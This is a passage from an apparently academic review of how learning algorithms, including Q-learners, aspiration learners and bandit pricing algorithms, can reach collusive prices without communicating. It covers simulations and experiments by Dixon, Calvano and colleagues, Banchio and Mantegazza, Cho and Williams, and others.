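| Round | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 31% | 1.50 |
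| 3 | 46% | 30% | 24% | 1.61 |
| 10 | 76% | 14% | 11% | 1.83 |
| 18 | 90% | 5% | 4% | 1.93 |

Pairs of firms in Dixon's model still reach cooperation by chance, but they need only one lucky round, whereas stochastic collusion requires a run of them. One round is enough because a satisfied firm repeats its move with certainty, as in Rapoport and Chammah's chain.

Dixon's firms can't settle for mutual defection for long, because their aspiration level moves. Each market that starts to collude raises the average profit that all the others have to match, so firms can become dissatisfied even though nothing has changed in their own market. Learners with a fixed aspiration level of 0.5 could settle for mutual defection, since it gives a payoff of 1.

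The process can be slow when firms have many options. Dixon also simulated markets in which each firm chose one of 21 output levels, and the price fell as total output rose. If both firms in a market were experimenting at random, they had a 1 in 441 chance of choosing the collusive pair of outputs in any round. Early on, more markets were at the Nash equilibrium than at the collusive outputs. But once the average profit rose above the Nash profit, all the firms at the Nash equilibrium began experimenting at the same time. Episodes like this made average profits plunge temporarily.

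The result depends on several assumptions. If firms that fell short always switched to the best reply to their rival, they would switch only to defection, though even a tiny chance of trying something else restores the result. The size of the temptation payoff, T, also matters. If T were 6, a market with one defector would earn an average of 3 per firm, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. With random switching, the economy's average profit would then settle at 2.125, so even colluding firms would fall short, and only one market in eight would be colluding at any time.

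Differences between firms cause a similar problem. A firm with higher costs than its rival may earn less than the average even when it colludes, and Dixon has to lower such firms' aspirations to keep them from experimenting. The theorem also requires satisfied firms to stop experimenting eventually, so it doesn't cover firms that keep making occasional mistakes.

The outcome depends most on whom firms compare themselves with. Dixon's firms compare themselves with the whole economy. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that firms end up competing fiercely if they look only at their own market and copy whichever rival earned the most.

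### Human sellers over 1,200 periods

Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, tested how people behave when they can copy their rivals in this way. They used a Cournot game, in which sellers choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises, so producing little is the cooperative move. The 72 students played in groups of two or three. They didn't know how quantities determined profits, but after each period they saw what everyone in their group had produced and earned. The experiment ran for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, in three blocks of 400 with new partners in each block, while earlier experiments of this kind had usually lasted about 50 periods.

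The table compares the median quantity per seller with three benchmarks. At the fully competitive quantity, the price only just covers the cost of a unit.

| | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully competitive | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Students, periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Students, periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Students, periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
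| Students, periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

An experiment that stopped after 50 periods would have found strong competition. After period 50, output fell below the Nash level. Most pairs ended close to full collusion, but some still produced far more, which raised the mean for pairs in the last block to 1.34. Groups of three moved only part of the way toward collusion, and their results varied much more.

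Imitation explains the early competition. All sellers get the same price, so whoever sells the most earns the most, as long as the price is above cost. Suppose one seller produces 3 units and earns 31 points, while the other produces 4 and earns 39. If the first copies the second, both earn 30, which is less than either earned before.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how strongly different rules influenced each change in quantity, to see what replaced imitation. On a scale where 1 would mean copying fully, the pull toward the highest quantity in the market fell among pairs from 0.59 in the first 50 periods to 0.10 in the last 50. The pull toward the rival's quantity, whether high or low, rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Throughout the experiment, players also tended to keep changing their output in the same direction after a change that raised their profit, and to reverse direction after one that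 lowered it.

This last rule is closely related to the law of effect and can produce cooperation in much the same way. If both sellers happen to cut output together, the price rises, both earn more, and both cut again. Matching the rival's quantity helps by keeping the two moving together. It also punishes a seller who expands, since the rival soon expands too, and rewards one who cuts back. Among pairs, the average spell of collusion grew from 24 periods in the first block to 174 in the last, and the average time outside collusion after a breakdown fell from 68 periods to 14.

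The players did not work out the equilibrium. When Friedman and colleagues gave some of them a paid quiz, all 12 from the two-seller groups wrongly thought that doubling their output would pay off against a rival at the Nash quantity. But they knew more than Macy's learners. They could see their rivals' choices, all 12 recognised that a seller could profit by expanding when the other held back, and players raised output again near the end of a block, when rivals had little time left to retaliate. The experiment shows that people can reach collusion through simple rules and a lot of experience, but it doesn't show that they keep colluding just because they are satisfied.

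### How Q-learning works

While economists were studying people and firms, computer scientists had developed their own trial-and-error learners. Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 for a single decision maker in a stable environment. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future profit from each action in each situation, or "state". After each action it updates only the estimate for the action it took in the state it was in:

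new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + d × highest Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, which now sets how far one outcome moves an estimate rather than a probability. As before, d is the weight given to the next round's payoff.

Suppose a seller with α = 0.15 and d = 0.95 values the high price at 5, and 5 is also the highest estimate in the next state. If both sellers charge the high price, the seller earns 0.338 and its estimate rises to 5.013. If the rival undercuts it, the seller earns 0.118 and the estimate falls to 4.980. The seller changes its usual price only when the estimate for another price becomes higher.

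Unlike a Bush–Mosteller learner, a Q-learner has no aspiration level. It compares its options with each other, so it will switch away from even a price that earns a good profit if another seems better.

A Q-learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking one at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better option. In many versions, it explores less often over time.

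The state determines what the learner can react to. If it includes the prices both sellers charged in the last period, a seller can learn to charge one price after its rival has kept prices high and another after the rival has undercut it. A seller without memory has only one estimate for each price, so it can't respond to what its rival just did.

A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy under suitable conditions, most importantly enough exploration. This guarantee does not hold when two Q-learners play each other, because each one's learning changes the other's environment.

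### Waltman and Kaymak's quantity setters

Waltman and Kaymak showed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (2006) that, under certain assumptions, Q-learners may cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and so may fail to play a Nash equilibrium. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), they simulated firms that used Q-learning to choose their output. The firms generally learned to collude, though usually not fully.

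They described Q-learning as one of the few learning models that could explain collusion between firms that could neither punish nor communicate with each other. Some of their firms remembered past actions and valued future profits, while others had no memory and cared only about the current period. Both kinds cut their output below the Nash level, and the firms without memory cut it further.

### Calvano and colleagues' price setters

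In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) treated that last result as a reason for doubt. If firms that can't punish each other raise prices the most, they may have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues asked whether Q-learners could reach high prices that were in each one's interest, given what the other would do. The answer mattered for competition law, which typically targets explicit agreements, because these programs never communicate and aren't instructed to collude.

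Their basic market has 15 possible prices, ranging from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Den Boer and colleagues later took their two-price example from the same market. Each seller remembers both prices from the last period, so there are 225 states and each seller has 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each state.

The sellers began by choosing prices almost entirely at random and explored less over time. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice was 67 percent after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once both sellers' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the rate at which exploration declined.

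They measured success by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The gain is 0 percent if the sellers earn the Nash profit and 100 percent if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. It ranged from about 70 to 90 percent across all the combinations and was 85 percent in the main experiment. With the profits given earlier, a gain of 85 percent means each seller earned about 0.320 a period, 44 percent more than at the Nash price.

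Sellers reached these profits in different ways. In the main experiment, both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28 percent of pairs, and on different constant prices in 37 percent. The rest cycled through prices, usually repeating every two periods. Changing the market reduced the profit gain but didn't remove it.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
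| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random (larger shocks) | 70% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

As sellers are added, the gain falls much less than the odds of a chance match between independent players would suggest. Part of the fall came from less thorough learning, because a third seller increases the number of estimates to about 50,000. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore for longer, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent.

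With settings in the middle of the range, pairs took 850,000 periods on average to learn, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and firms might train their programs before using them. To test how well such training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

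Den Boer and colleagues think the delay refutes the claim that sellers profit from colluding. In the simulations, each period's profit counts for 95 percent as much as the previous period's, so everything earned after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to the total value of a seller's profits. A gain that arrives hundreds of thousands of periods later is therefore worth practically nothing. This is a strong objection to the idea that firms would want these particular programs, but it leaves open whether the programs' eventual behaviour is collusive.

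### What happens after a price cut

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Such prices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game because rivals' responses make undercutting unprofitable.

To see how the algorithms responded to a price cut, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for one period. On average, the other seller cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned gradually to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. The forced cut lowered the value of the first seller's profits in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

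After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. This looks like punishment, which has to lower the profits of the seller being punished. If the sellers' habits were simply pulling prices back to normal, there would be no reason for prices to fall further first.

Removing the conditions for punishment gave similar evidence. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse list of prices would produce by itself. When sellers cared little about the future (d = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16 percent, of which up to 12 points could come from rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available one. Harsher punishments also correlated with higher profits (0.76) across the range of learning rates and exploration speeds.

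Collusion between Q-learners is quite different from stochastic collusion. Macy's learners react only to the latest payoff, so an accidental defection encourages them to defect again. A Q-learner's estimates also include later profits, so it can learn that undercutting doesn't pay.

Den Boer and colleagues object that a price cut followed by a recovery doesn't prove that each seller deters the other. In their two-price market, suppose seller B responds to a price cut by seller A by cutting its own price, and both then return to the high price. A loses by cutting, just as in Calvano and colleagues' test. But A might keep charging the high price whenever B undercuts it. B could then undercut A forever, so the pair is not in equilibrium. A test that forced only A to cut would still seem to reveal collusion.

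They also ran Q-learners in this market and found that 41 percent of pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, in which sellers charge the high price after any period when their prices matched and the low price after any mismatch. Another 2 percent charged the high price until the first price cut and the low price forever afterwards. Both strategies are equilibria with punishment. Both sellers charged the high price in about 75 percent of periods, so many high prices came from pairs that had not settled on either strategy.

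Calvano and colleagues have stronger evidence from the 15-price market than the price pattern alone. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each seller's prices were an exact best response to the other's strategy, and these pairs had the same average profit gain of 85 percent. Undercutting a rival at such high prices raises profit immediately, so if holding back is still the best response, undercutting must reduce later profit by more. The sellers in den Boer and colleagues' counterexample would fail this best-response test. The evidence from the other sessions is less clear, although sellers there were usually close to a best response too.

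Some Q-learners therefore do collude in the repeated-game sense, but in 2020 it was still an open question whether high prices between algorithms require punishment. Calvano and colleagues' sellers priced almost competitively without memory, while Waltman and Kaymak's restricted their output most when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Calvano and colleagues suspect that Waltman and Kaymak's sellers had failed to optimise, and expect firms to drop programs that perform so badly. But buyers pay the same high price whether or not a threat supports it, and Macy had already shown that cooperation can last between learners that have never learned to make threats.

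## How prices can rise without threats of punishment

Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless sellers held back their output even though they had no way to punish a rival. Later work offers several explanations, which differ in how large a role they give to chance.

### How an estimate goes out of date

A memoryless Q-learner has only one estimate for cooperating, Q_C, and one for defecting, Q_D. If it also ignores the future, the update for the move it just made reduces to:

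new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff

The estimate for the other move does not change. It still reflects what that move earned when the learner last tried it, even if the other player has since changed its behaviour.

The table shows two such learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. The learning rate α is 0.5, which is high but keeps the example short. Each player makes the move with the higher estimate, except that player 1 explores defection in round 1.

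| Round | Moves | Payoffs | Player 1: Q_C and Q_D | Player 2: Q_C and Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3.00 and 2.50 | 3.00 and 2.50 |
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3.00 and 3.25 | 1.50 and 2.50 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 3.00 and 2.13 | 1.50 and 1.75 |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 1.50 and 2.13 | 1.50 and 2.88 |
| 4 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.50 and 1.56 | 1.50 and 1.94 |
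| 5 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.50 and 1.28 | 1.50 and 1.47 |
| 6 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.25 and 1.28 | 2.25 and 1.47 |
| 7 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.63 and 1.28 | 2.63 and 1.47 |

One exploratory defection ended cooperation, which returned five rounds later. In rounds 4 and 5, mutual defection pulled both players' estimates for defection down toward 1. Their estimates for cooperation stayed at 1.5 because neither player was cooperating. As a result, both players came to rate cooperation above defection in the same round.

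The timing of exploration matters. If player 2 had explored cooperation in round 4, it would have earned 0 and lowered its estimate for cooperation to 0.75. Mutual defection yields 1, so its estimate for defection could never have fallen that low, and it would have kept defecting. Player 1 would soon have tried cooperating alone and ended up in the same position.

Once both players are stuck like this, they can escape if both try cooperating in the same round. Each then earns 3, which raises its estimate of cooperation's value to at least 1.5. If each tries cooperation 5 percent of the time, this happens about once in 400 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such round raises an estimate near zero by only about 0.3, so the players would need four in quick succession. As with Bush–Mosteller learners, smaller steps make an escape by luck much less likely.

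### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls the link between such learners "spontaneous coupling". The learners explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each payoff depends on both learners' moves. In simulations with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a weight of 0.9 on the next round, pairs of learners alternated unpredictably between cooperation and defection. When the benefit of cooperating was large enough, they cooperated most of the time.

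To analyse these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the jumps in the estimates with a smooth flow, much as Izquierdo and colleagues did for Bush–Mosteller learners. Let ε be the exploration rate, the share of rounds in which a player chooses at random. With two moves, a player then makes the lower-rated move with probability ε ÷ 2. For players who ignore the future and both rate cooperation higher, the flow is:

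dQ_C/dt = α(1 − ε/2) × (average payoff from cooperating − Q_C)

dQ_D/dt = α(ε/2) × (average payoff from defecting − Q_D)

When both learners rate defection higher, the two speeds swap. The next table gives the speeds for the same Prisoner's Dilemma when ε is 0.1.

| Higher-rated move | Estimate | Speed | Value it moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Q_C | 0.95α | 2.85 |
| Cooperate | Q_D | 0.05α | 3.85 |
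| Defect | Q_C | 0.05α | 0.15 |
| Defect | Q_D | 0.95α | 1.15 |

Suppose all the estimates are close to 2.85. While the players cooperate, they occasionally explore by defecting, which yields a high payoff against a cooperator, so Q_D rises slowly, at about 0.05α. Once it overtakes Q_C, both players defect, and Q_D falls at about 1.6α, 32 times as fast. Q_C hardly changes in the meantime, so it is soon the higher estimate again. The players therefore rate cooperation higher about 97 percent of the time, even though defecting would always have yielded more in the current round.

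Banchio and Mantegazza proved when this can happen for two players who start with the same estimates. In their version of the game, each player has two dollars and can put them in a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. A cooperative resting point exists only if the exploration rate is below:

1 − √((2 − g) ÷ g)

The game in the tables is their game with g = 1.5, rescaled, so the limit on the exploration rate is about 0.42. At a rate of 0.4, the players would rate cooperation above defection two thirds of the time. Above 0.42, they would always end up defecting, and they can also do so below the limit if they start from unfavourable estimates.

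The explanation depends on the two estimates changing at different speeds. Suppose a player could work out what the other move would have earned and update both estimates every round. In this game, defecting always pays exactly 1 more than cooperating, so the gap between the estimates would follow:

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + α

The gap approaches 1 whatever the other player does, and the player learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that learners who update all their estimates at the same speed learn to play a dominant strategy (a move that is at least as good as any other whatever the rivals do). The cooperation disappears when the estimates stay current, which is good evidence that out-of-date estimates cause it.

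Learners can be coupled without making identical moves. Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers that chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was a dominant strategy, and more than half of the 50 runs ended with both advertisers doing so. But in 18 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which doubled its expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 a round.

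### Does memoryless cooperation last?

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) concludes that collusion doesn't last forever if the learners keep exploring. The paper studies a class of games in which players gain by undercutting each other, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without exploration, any outcome in which both players make the same move can continue indefinitely, but with constant exploration, only the Nash outcome is stochastically stable.

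The worked example suggests that this happens because one player exploring alone can end cooperation, but both must explore cooperation at once to restore it. Suppose the pair in the first table cooperates for many more rounds, then player 1 explores defection twice, many rounds apart. The second exploration starts a sequence that leaves both players' estimates for cooperation at 0.75, so both defect. The same imbalance favoured defection among Bush–Mosteller learners with an aspiration level of 0.5.

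Cooperation can take an extremely long time to collapse. Xu and Zhao found that the time to reach the Nash outcome grows faster than exponentially as learners give more weight to the future. This is partly because exploration makes bad moves look better than they are. If a learner earns 3 every round from cooperating and gives the next round a weight of 0.95, its estimated value for cooperation is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. When it tries a move that pays 1, the update pulls that move's estimate toward 1 + 0.95 × 60 = 58, although making that move forever would be worth only 20.

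These inflated estimates interrupt the fall in prices toward the Nash outcome. A learner that undercuts its rival may earn less than it estimated, so both learners return to higher prices. Each time this happens, the estimates are partly corrected, but further exploration inflates them again. Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk that ends only when it reaches the Nash outcome. When they stopped even one learner from exploring unprofitable moves, the pair reached that outcome within a manageable time.

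Their conclusion is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's. The smooth flow describes learners whose steps become very small while they keep exploring at a fixed rate. Stochastic stability describes learners with steps of a fixed size who explore very rarely and have unlimited time. The average motion can therefore sustain cooperation for a long time before bad luck ends it. In contrast, the average motion keeps Bush–Mosteller learners with an aspiration level of 2 in the trap until good luck eventually gets them out.

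Other studies suggest that cooperation between memoryless learners is temporary. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), pairs of Q-learners left defection fairly often over 10,000 periods, but joint cooperation was brief. The estimates for the two moves stayed close for a while, then both fell so low that the players became trapped in defection again. More exploration and faster learning made it easier to leave defection but harder to sustain cooperation. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports temporary cooperation and oscillations for memoryless learners that choose a move more often the higher they rate it, instead of nearly always picking the top one.

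### When randomness helps learners cooperate

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) isolates the role of chance. Its learners remember both moves from the last round, so the cooperation they find can include punishment. They can settle into three pairs of strategies: both always defect, both cooperate only after a round of mutual cooperation, or both play win-stay, lose-shift. Only the last pair reliably returns to cooperation after a mistake.

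Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the randomness from learning. They updated the players' estimates using the exact average results of the current strategies, so only the starting estimates varied. At best, 40 to 50 percent of 250 random starts led to win-stay, lose-shift. They then had each player learn from a limited sample, keeping its strategy fixed for a few thousand rounds and updating its estimates from the results. With this change, win-stay, lose-shift became steadily more common, reaching more than 80 percent of 1,000 runs.

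The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the best results without randomness came from learning and exploration rates below 0.1, while the main random runs used a learning rate of 0.3 and an exploration rate of 0.1. This difference probably understates the benefit of randomness, since most starts led to defection when learners without randomness used such high rates. Changing the number of rounds between updates had no consistent effect, so more randomness is not always better.

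Barfuss and Meylahn suspected that win-stay, lose-shift became more common because it is harder to leave by chance than the other two pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned a similar idea into a prediction. Their Q-learners also remember one round, but they explore at a constant rate and so never settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore asked how much of the time the two learners cooperate.

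A player changes its strategy when the order of its two estimates reverses in one of the four situations it can remember. Meylahn and Schäfer treated the smallest gap between the two estimates as the barrier that random fluctuations must overcome. They predicted that cooperation would dominate if this barrier was larger under win-stay, lose-shift than under permanent defection. When exploration is very rare, their condition simplifies to:

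d × (R − P) > (T − R) + (P − S)

The right side is the sum of greed and fear, which also determined where Macy and Flache's learners hovered in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 2 if d is 1, so no d below 1 is large enough for cooperation. If R were 3.5, it would need a d above 0.6, or above about 0.77 with an exploration rate of 0.1.

To test the full condition, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each ten times for 200 million rounds. They scored the predictions with a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.5, and a perfect rule would score 1. Their condition scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The condition also fits Barfuss and Meylahn's result. For their first game, it requires a d above about 0.90 at an exploration rate of 0.1, and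 their learners used 0.99.

The condition is less favourable to cooperation in den Boer and colleagues' market with two prices, where greed and fear add up to 0.135 and R − P is only 0.115. Many of their pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, but this cooperation may depend on the learners ceasing to explore, since the condition suggests that constant exploration would make the low price more common.

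*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that learners who start out always defecting can reach win-stay, lose-shift with high probability if their learning and exploration rates are small enough. But the proof assumes a link between the players, because both use the same table of estimates, while Barfuss and Meylahn's learners each had their own.

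### Recurrent escapes to high prices

Chance plays the most visible role in the model of Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*. Two sellers each try to maximise their profit in the current period, so neither gives up profit now to influence what its rival does later. They have no costs, and each sells:

quantity = 1 − own price + 0.7 × rival's price

The Nash price is about 0.77, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.67. Each seller makes small random changes to its price and watches what its rival charges. It then fits a straight line to the data:

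rival's price = a + b × own price

If the seller believes this line, its best price is:

(1 + 0.7a) ÷ (2 − 1.4b)

When the sellers' random price changes are unrelated, the slope b is close to zero on average and both charge about 0.77. But sometimes both raise or lower their prices together by chance for several periods, and each concludes that its rival follows its lead. Suppose b rises to 0.3 for both sellers, with the line still passing through the Nash price. Each then raises its price to about 0.87, expecting the other to charge about 0.80. When each sees the other also charging 0.87, it estimates a steeper line and raises its price again.

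If only one seller had drawn this conclusion, its rival would have stayed near 0.77, and the estimated slope would have fallen back. Prices rise because both sellers make the same error at the same time, and each gives the other evidence for it. The rise slows near 1.67, where b is close to 1. Once prices stop climbing, unrelated random changes again dominate the data, and the slope estimates decline. One seller eventually makes a large price cut, the other undercuts it later, and both return gradually to the Nash price until another coincidence starts a new episode.

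Prices repeatedly escape from the Nash price, even though from nearby they always move back toward it on average. Cho and Williams used large deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events, to find the most likely escape path. If λ is the weight a seller gives to each new observation, the average wait for an escape grows roughly in proportion to e^(S ÷ λ), where S measures how unusual the necessary run of price changes is. A smaller λ therefore makes escapes exponentially rarer, as smaller steps did for Bush–Mosteller learners. Escapes also disappear as the number of sellers increases, as we would expect from coordination complexity.

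Smaller random price changes make escapes easier when sellers estimate a line relating their rival's price to their own, because they then have less evidence that the rival's price doesn't depend on theirs. If sellers instead assumed that the rival's price was constant, smaller changes would make escapes rarer.

In Cho and Williams's simulations, each seller's profit averaged 0.680, compared with 0.591 when both treated the rival's price as constant. The 0.680 average is about 36 percent of the way from the Nash profit to the joint maximum on the profit-gain scale that Calvano and colleagues used. Sellers whose estimates gave less and less weight to new data would eventually settle at the Nash price. Average profits therefore stay high only if sellers keep treating recent data as informative, as they might if they thought their rival's behaviour was changing.

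### How much of this is stochastic collusion?

The newer models share some features of stochastic collusion but not others.

| | Stochastic collusion | Spontaneous coupling | Random fluctuations with memory | Recurrent price escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of chance | Produces a run of matching moves | Not essential, as estimates move together on average | Shifts the players from one pair of strategies to another | Makes both prices move together |
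| Starting trap | Frequent mismatches and defection | Short phases of mutual defection | Strategies that lead to lasting defection | The Nash price |
| What supports cooperation | A payoff above the aspiration level | An out-of-date estimate of what cooperation pays | A strategy that punishes mismatches | A mistaken belief that the rival will follow |
| Effect of smaller steps | Escape becomes exponentially rarer | Cooperation can persist | Learning slows, sometimes with more cooperation | Escape becomes exponentially rarer |
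| End state | Lock-in, if nobody makes mistakes | Cycles | Long periods of cooperation | A return to the Nash price |

Cho and Williams's escapes are the closest match to stochastic collusion in how cooperation begins. In both, two independent players happen to move together, and each one's reaction makes further matching moves more likely. What follows is quite different, because high prices don't satisfy Cho and Williams's sellers in a way that stops them from changing their behaviour. These sellers also know more than Macy's learners, since they observe their rival's price and have a theory of how it responds.

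Spontaneous coupling is closer to stochastic collusion in how little the players know. Neither player needs to know that the other exists, and both move back toward cooperation because mutual defection disappoints them. Unlike stochastic collusion, spontaneous coupling doesn't need an unusual run of luck, since its cycles appear even in the smooth flow, where all randomness has averaged out.

A Q-learner turns away from a move once its estimate for that move falls below its estimate for the other one, so the other estimate acts somewhat like an aspiration level. In the example, players who ignore the future abandon mutual defection if their estimate for cooperation is above 1, and they continue mutual cooperation if their estimate for defection is below 3. The aspiration window in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same limits.

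This is only an analogy. Banchio and Mantegazza note that earlier models of aspiration learning produced similar collusion, but they don't describe the estimates as aspirations. Cho and Williams make a stronger claim about regret minimisation, another kind of algorithm, in which a learner tries to limit how far it falls short of the best move in hindsight. They call it "identical to the aspiration learning behavior".

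The analogy also fails when a Q-learner explores. A fixed aspiration level of 2 stays in the window, but a Q-learner's standards change with its payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator earns it 4, which raises its standard for judging cooperation toward a level that mutual cooperation can't meet. Cooperating against a defector earns it 0, which lowers its standard for judging defection to a level that mutual defection easily meets. These shifts resemble the harmful drift of aspirations in Macy and Flache's simulations, and they help explain why Q-learners cycle or get trapped.

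Barfuss and Meylahn cite Macy and Flache's 2002 paper and the 2008 paper by Izquierdo and colleagues. They present aspiration learning as a well-studied branch of reinforcement learning and ask whether cooperation also emerges in the branch that includes Q-learning. Banchio and Mantegazza cite neither paper. They do cite Karandikar and colleagues and Bendor, but still describe coupling as, to their knowledge, the first formal collusion scheme exclusive to artificial intelligence. That description fits their exact mechanism better than the general idea, because simple learners in models from the 1990s already reached cooperation without monitoring each other.

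Cho and Williams don't cite Macy and Flache either. They build on Williams's 2001 doctoral thesis, which had already found sudden joint price rises among sellers that estimated each other's reactions. Their mathematics also draws on *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a 2002 paper they wrote with Thomas Sargent. Economists and sociologists thus arrived separately at the idea that a rare coincidence can take learners away from an equilibrium, even though their average behaviour keeps returning them to it.

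## Which algorithms and market conditions produce high prices

Whether pricing algorithms charge high prices depends on details that a seller might consider purely technical. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired each of seven standard learning algorithms with every other and with a copy of itself. The two sellers in each pair offered the same product, and all buyers chose the cheaper seller. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near the competitive price.

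The clearest exception was the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. When two copies of it faced each other, prices settled 93 percent of the way from the cost of a unit to the highest price allowed. The other two exceptions involved PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts its whole pricing policy to raise its total profit. PPO usually ended up competing, but not against UCB or an algorithm that predicts its rival's price from the rival's recent prices.

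In this market, a slightly lower price wins every buyer, so undercutting is very attractive. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners kept prices high in a market where the products differed and a price cut won only some of the rival's buyers.

### How much the sellers explore

UCB is a bandit algorithm, so it records only what each of its own actions has earned and ignores rivals' prices. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) had pairs of bandit learners play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging a high price. Each learner rates a price by its average profit over all rounds in which it charged that price.

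Suppose the payoffs are again 4, 3, 1 and 0. Let x be the share of a learner's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged the high price, and y the share of its low-price rounds in which its rival also charged the low price. The high price has then earned 3x on average, and the low price 4 − 3y. The learner rates the high price above the low one when:

x + y > 4/3

If the two sellers choose independently, x + y averages 1, so the low price looks better. They come to prefer the high price only if their moves match much more often than independent choices would. A long enough run of chance matches could produce that preference, but whether it forms and lasts depends on how the learners explore.

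Bandit learners that explore at a fixed rate always end up preferring the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners also explored at a fixed rate, yet they could cooperate most of the time, probably because they average payoffs differently. A Q-learner gives recent payoffs more weight, so its estimates keep moving and can cycle. These bandits weight all past payoffs equally, so their estimates eventually settle.

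Other bandit learners choose at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to whichever price earned more. As in stochastic collusion, these learners can arrive at lasting high prices by luck. If both sellers try the two prices equally often, this requires their prices to match in more than two thirds of the exploratory rounds, which is less likely the longer they explore. With these payoffs, Douglas and colleagues' approximation implies that the chance of high prices eventually halves with about every 12 extra exploratory rounds.

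If exploration fades gradually instead, the result depends mainly on the payoffs. Both sellers usually settle on the low price first, so its average profit falls toward P. When S is 0, the high price keeps an average profit of roughly a quarter of R, because the rival also charged it in about a quarter of the learner's high-price trials. The sellers therefore tend to switch to the high price if P is less than a quarter of R. With P = 1 and R = 3 they usually compete, but with P = 0.5 they would usually end up charging the high price.

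UCB never chooses at random. It adds to each price's average profit a bonus that shrinks the more often it has tried that price, then charges the price with the highest total. Two identical copies make the same first move, earn the same profit and so make the same second move. Because their prices always match, each finds that the high price earns 3 and the low price earns 1. Douglas and colleagues proved that identical bandit learners that never randomise always come to prefer the high price. These sellers know as little as Macy's learners, but they don't depend on chance to reach the high price.

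Small differences between the copies make high prices less common but don't eliminate them. When two UCB sellers had different bonus settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games ended with both preferring the high price. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 percent of 71,000 games ended the same way.

Random demand makes the outcome harder to predict. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals. If these sellers keep varying their prices enough, they converge to the competitive price. If the variation fades too quickly, they can settle at many different prices. In one simulated market, the competitive price was about 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit was about 2.08. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive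 price, one near the joint-profit price, and one near neither.

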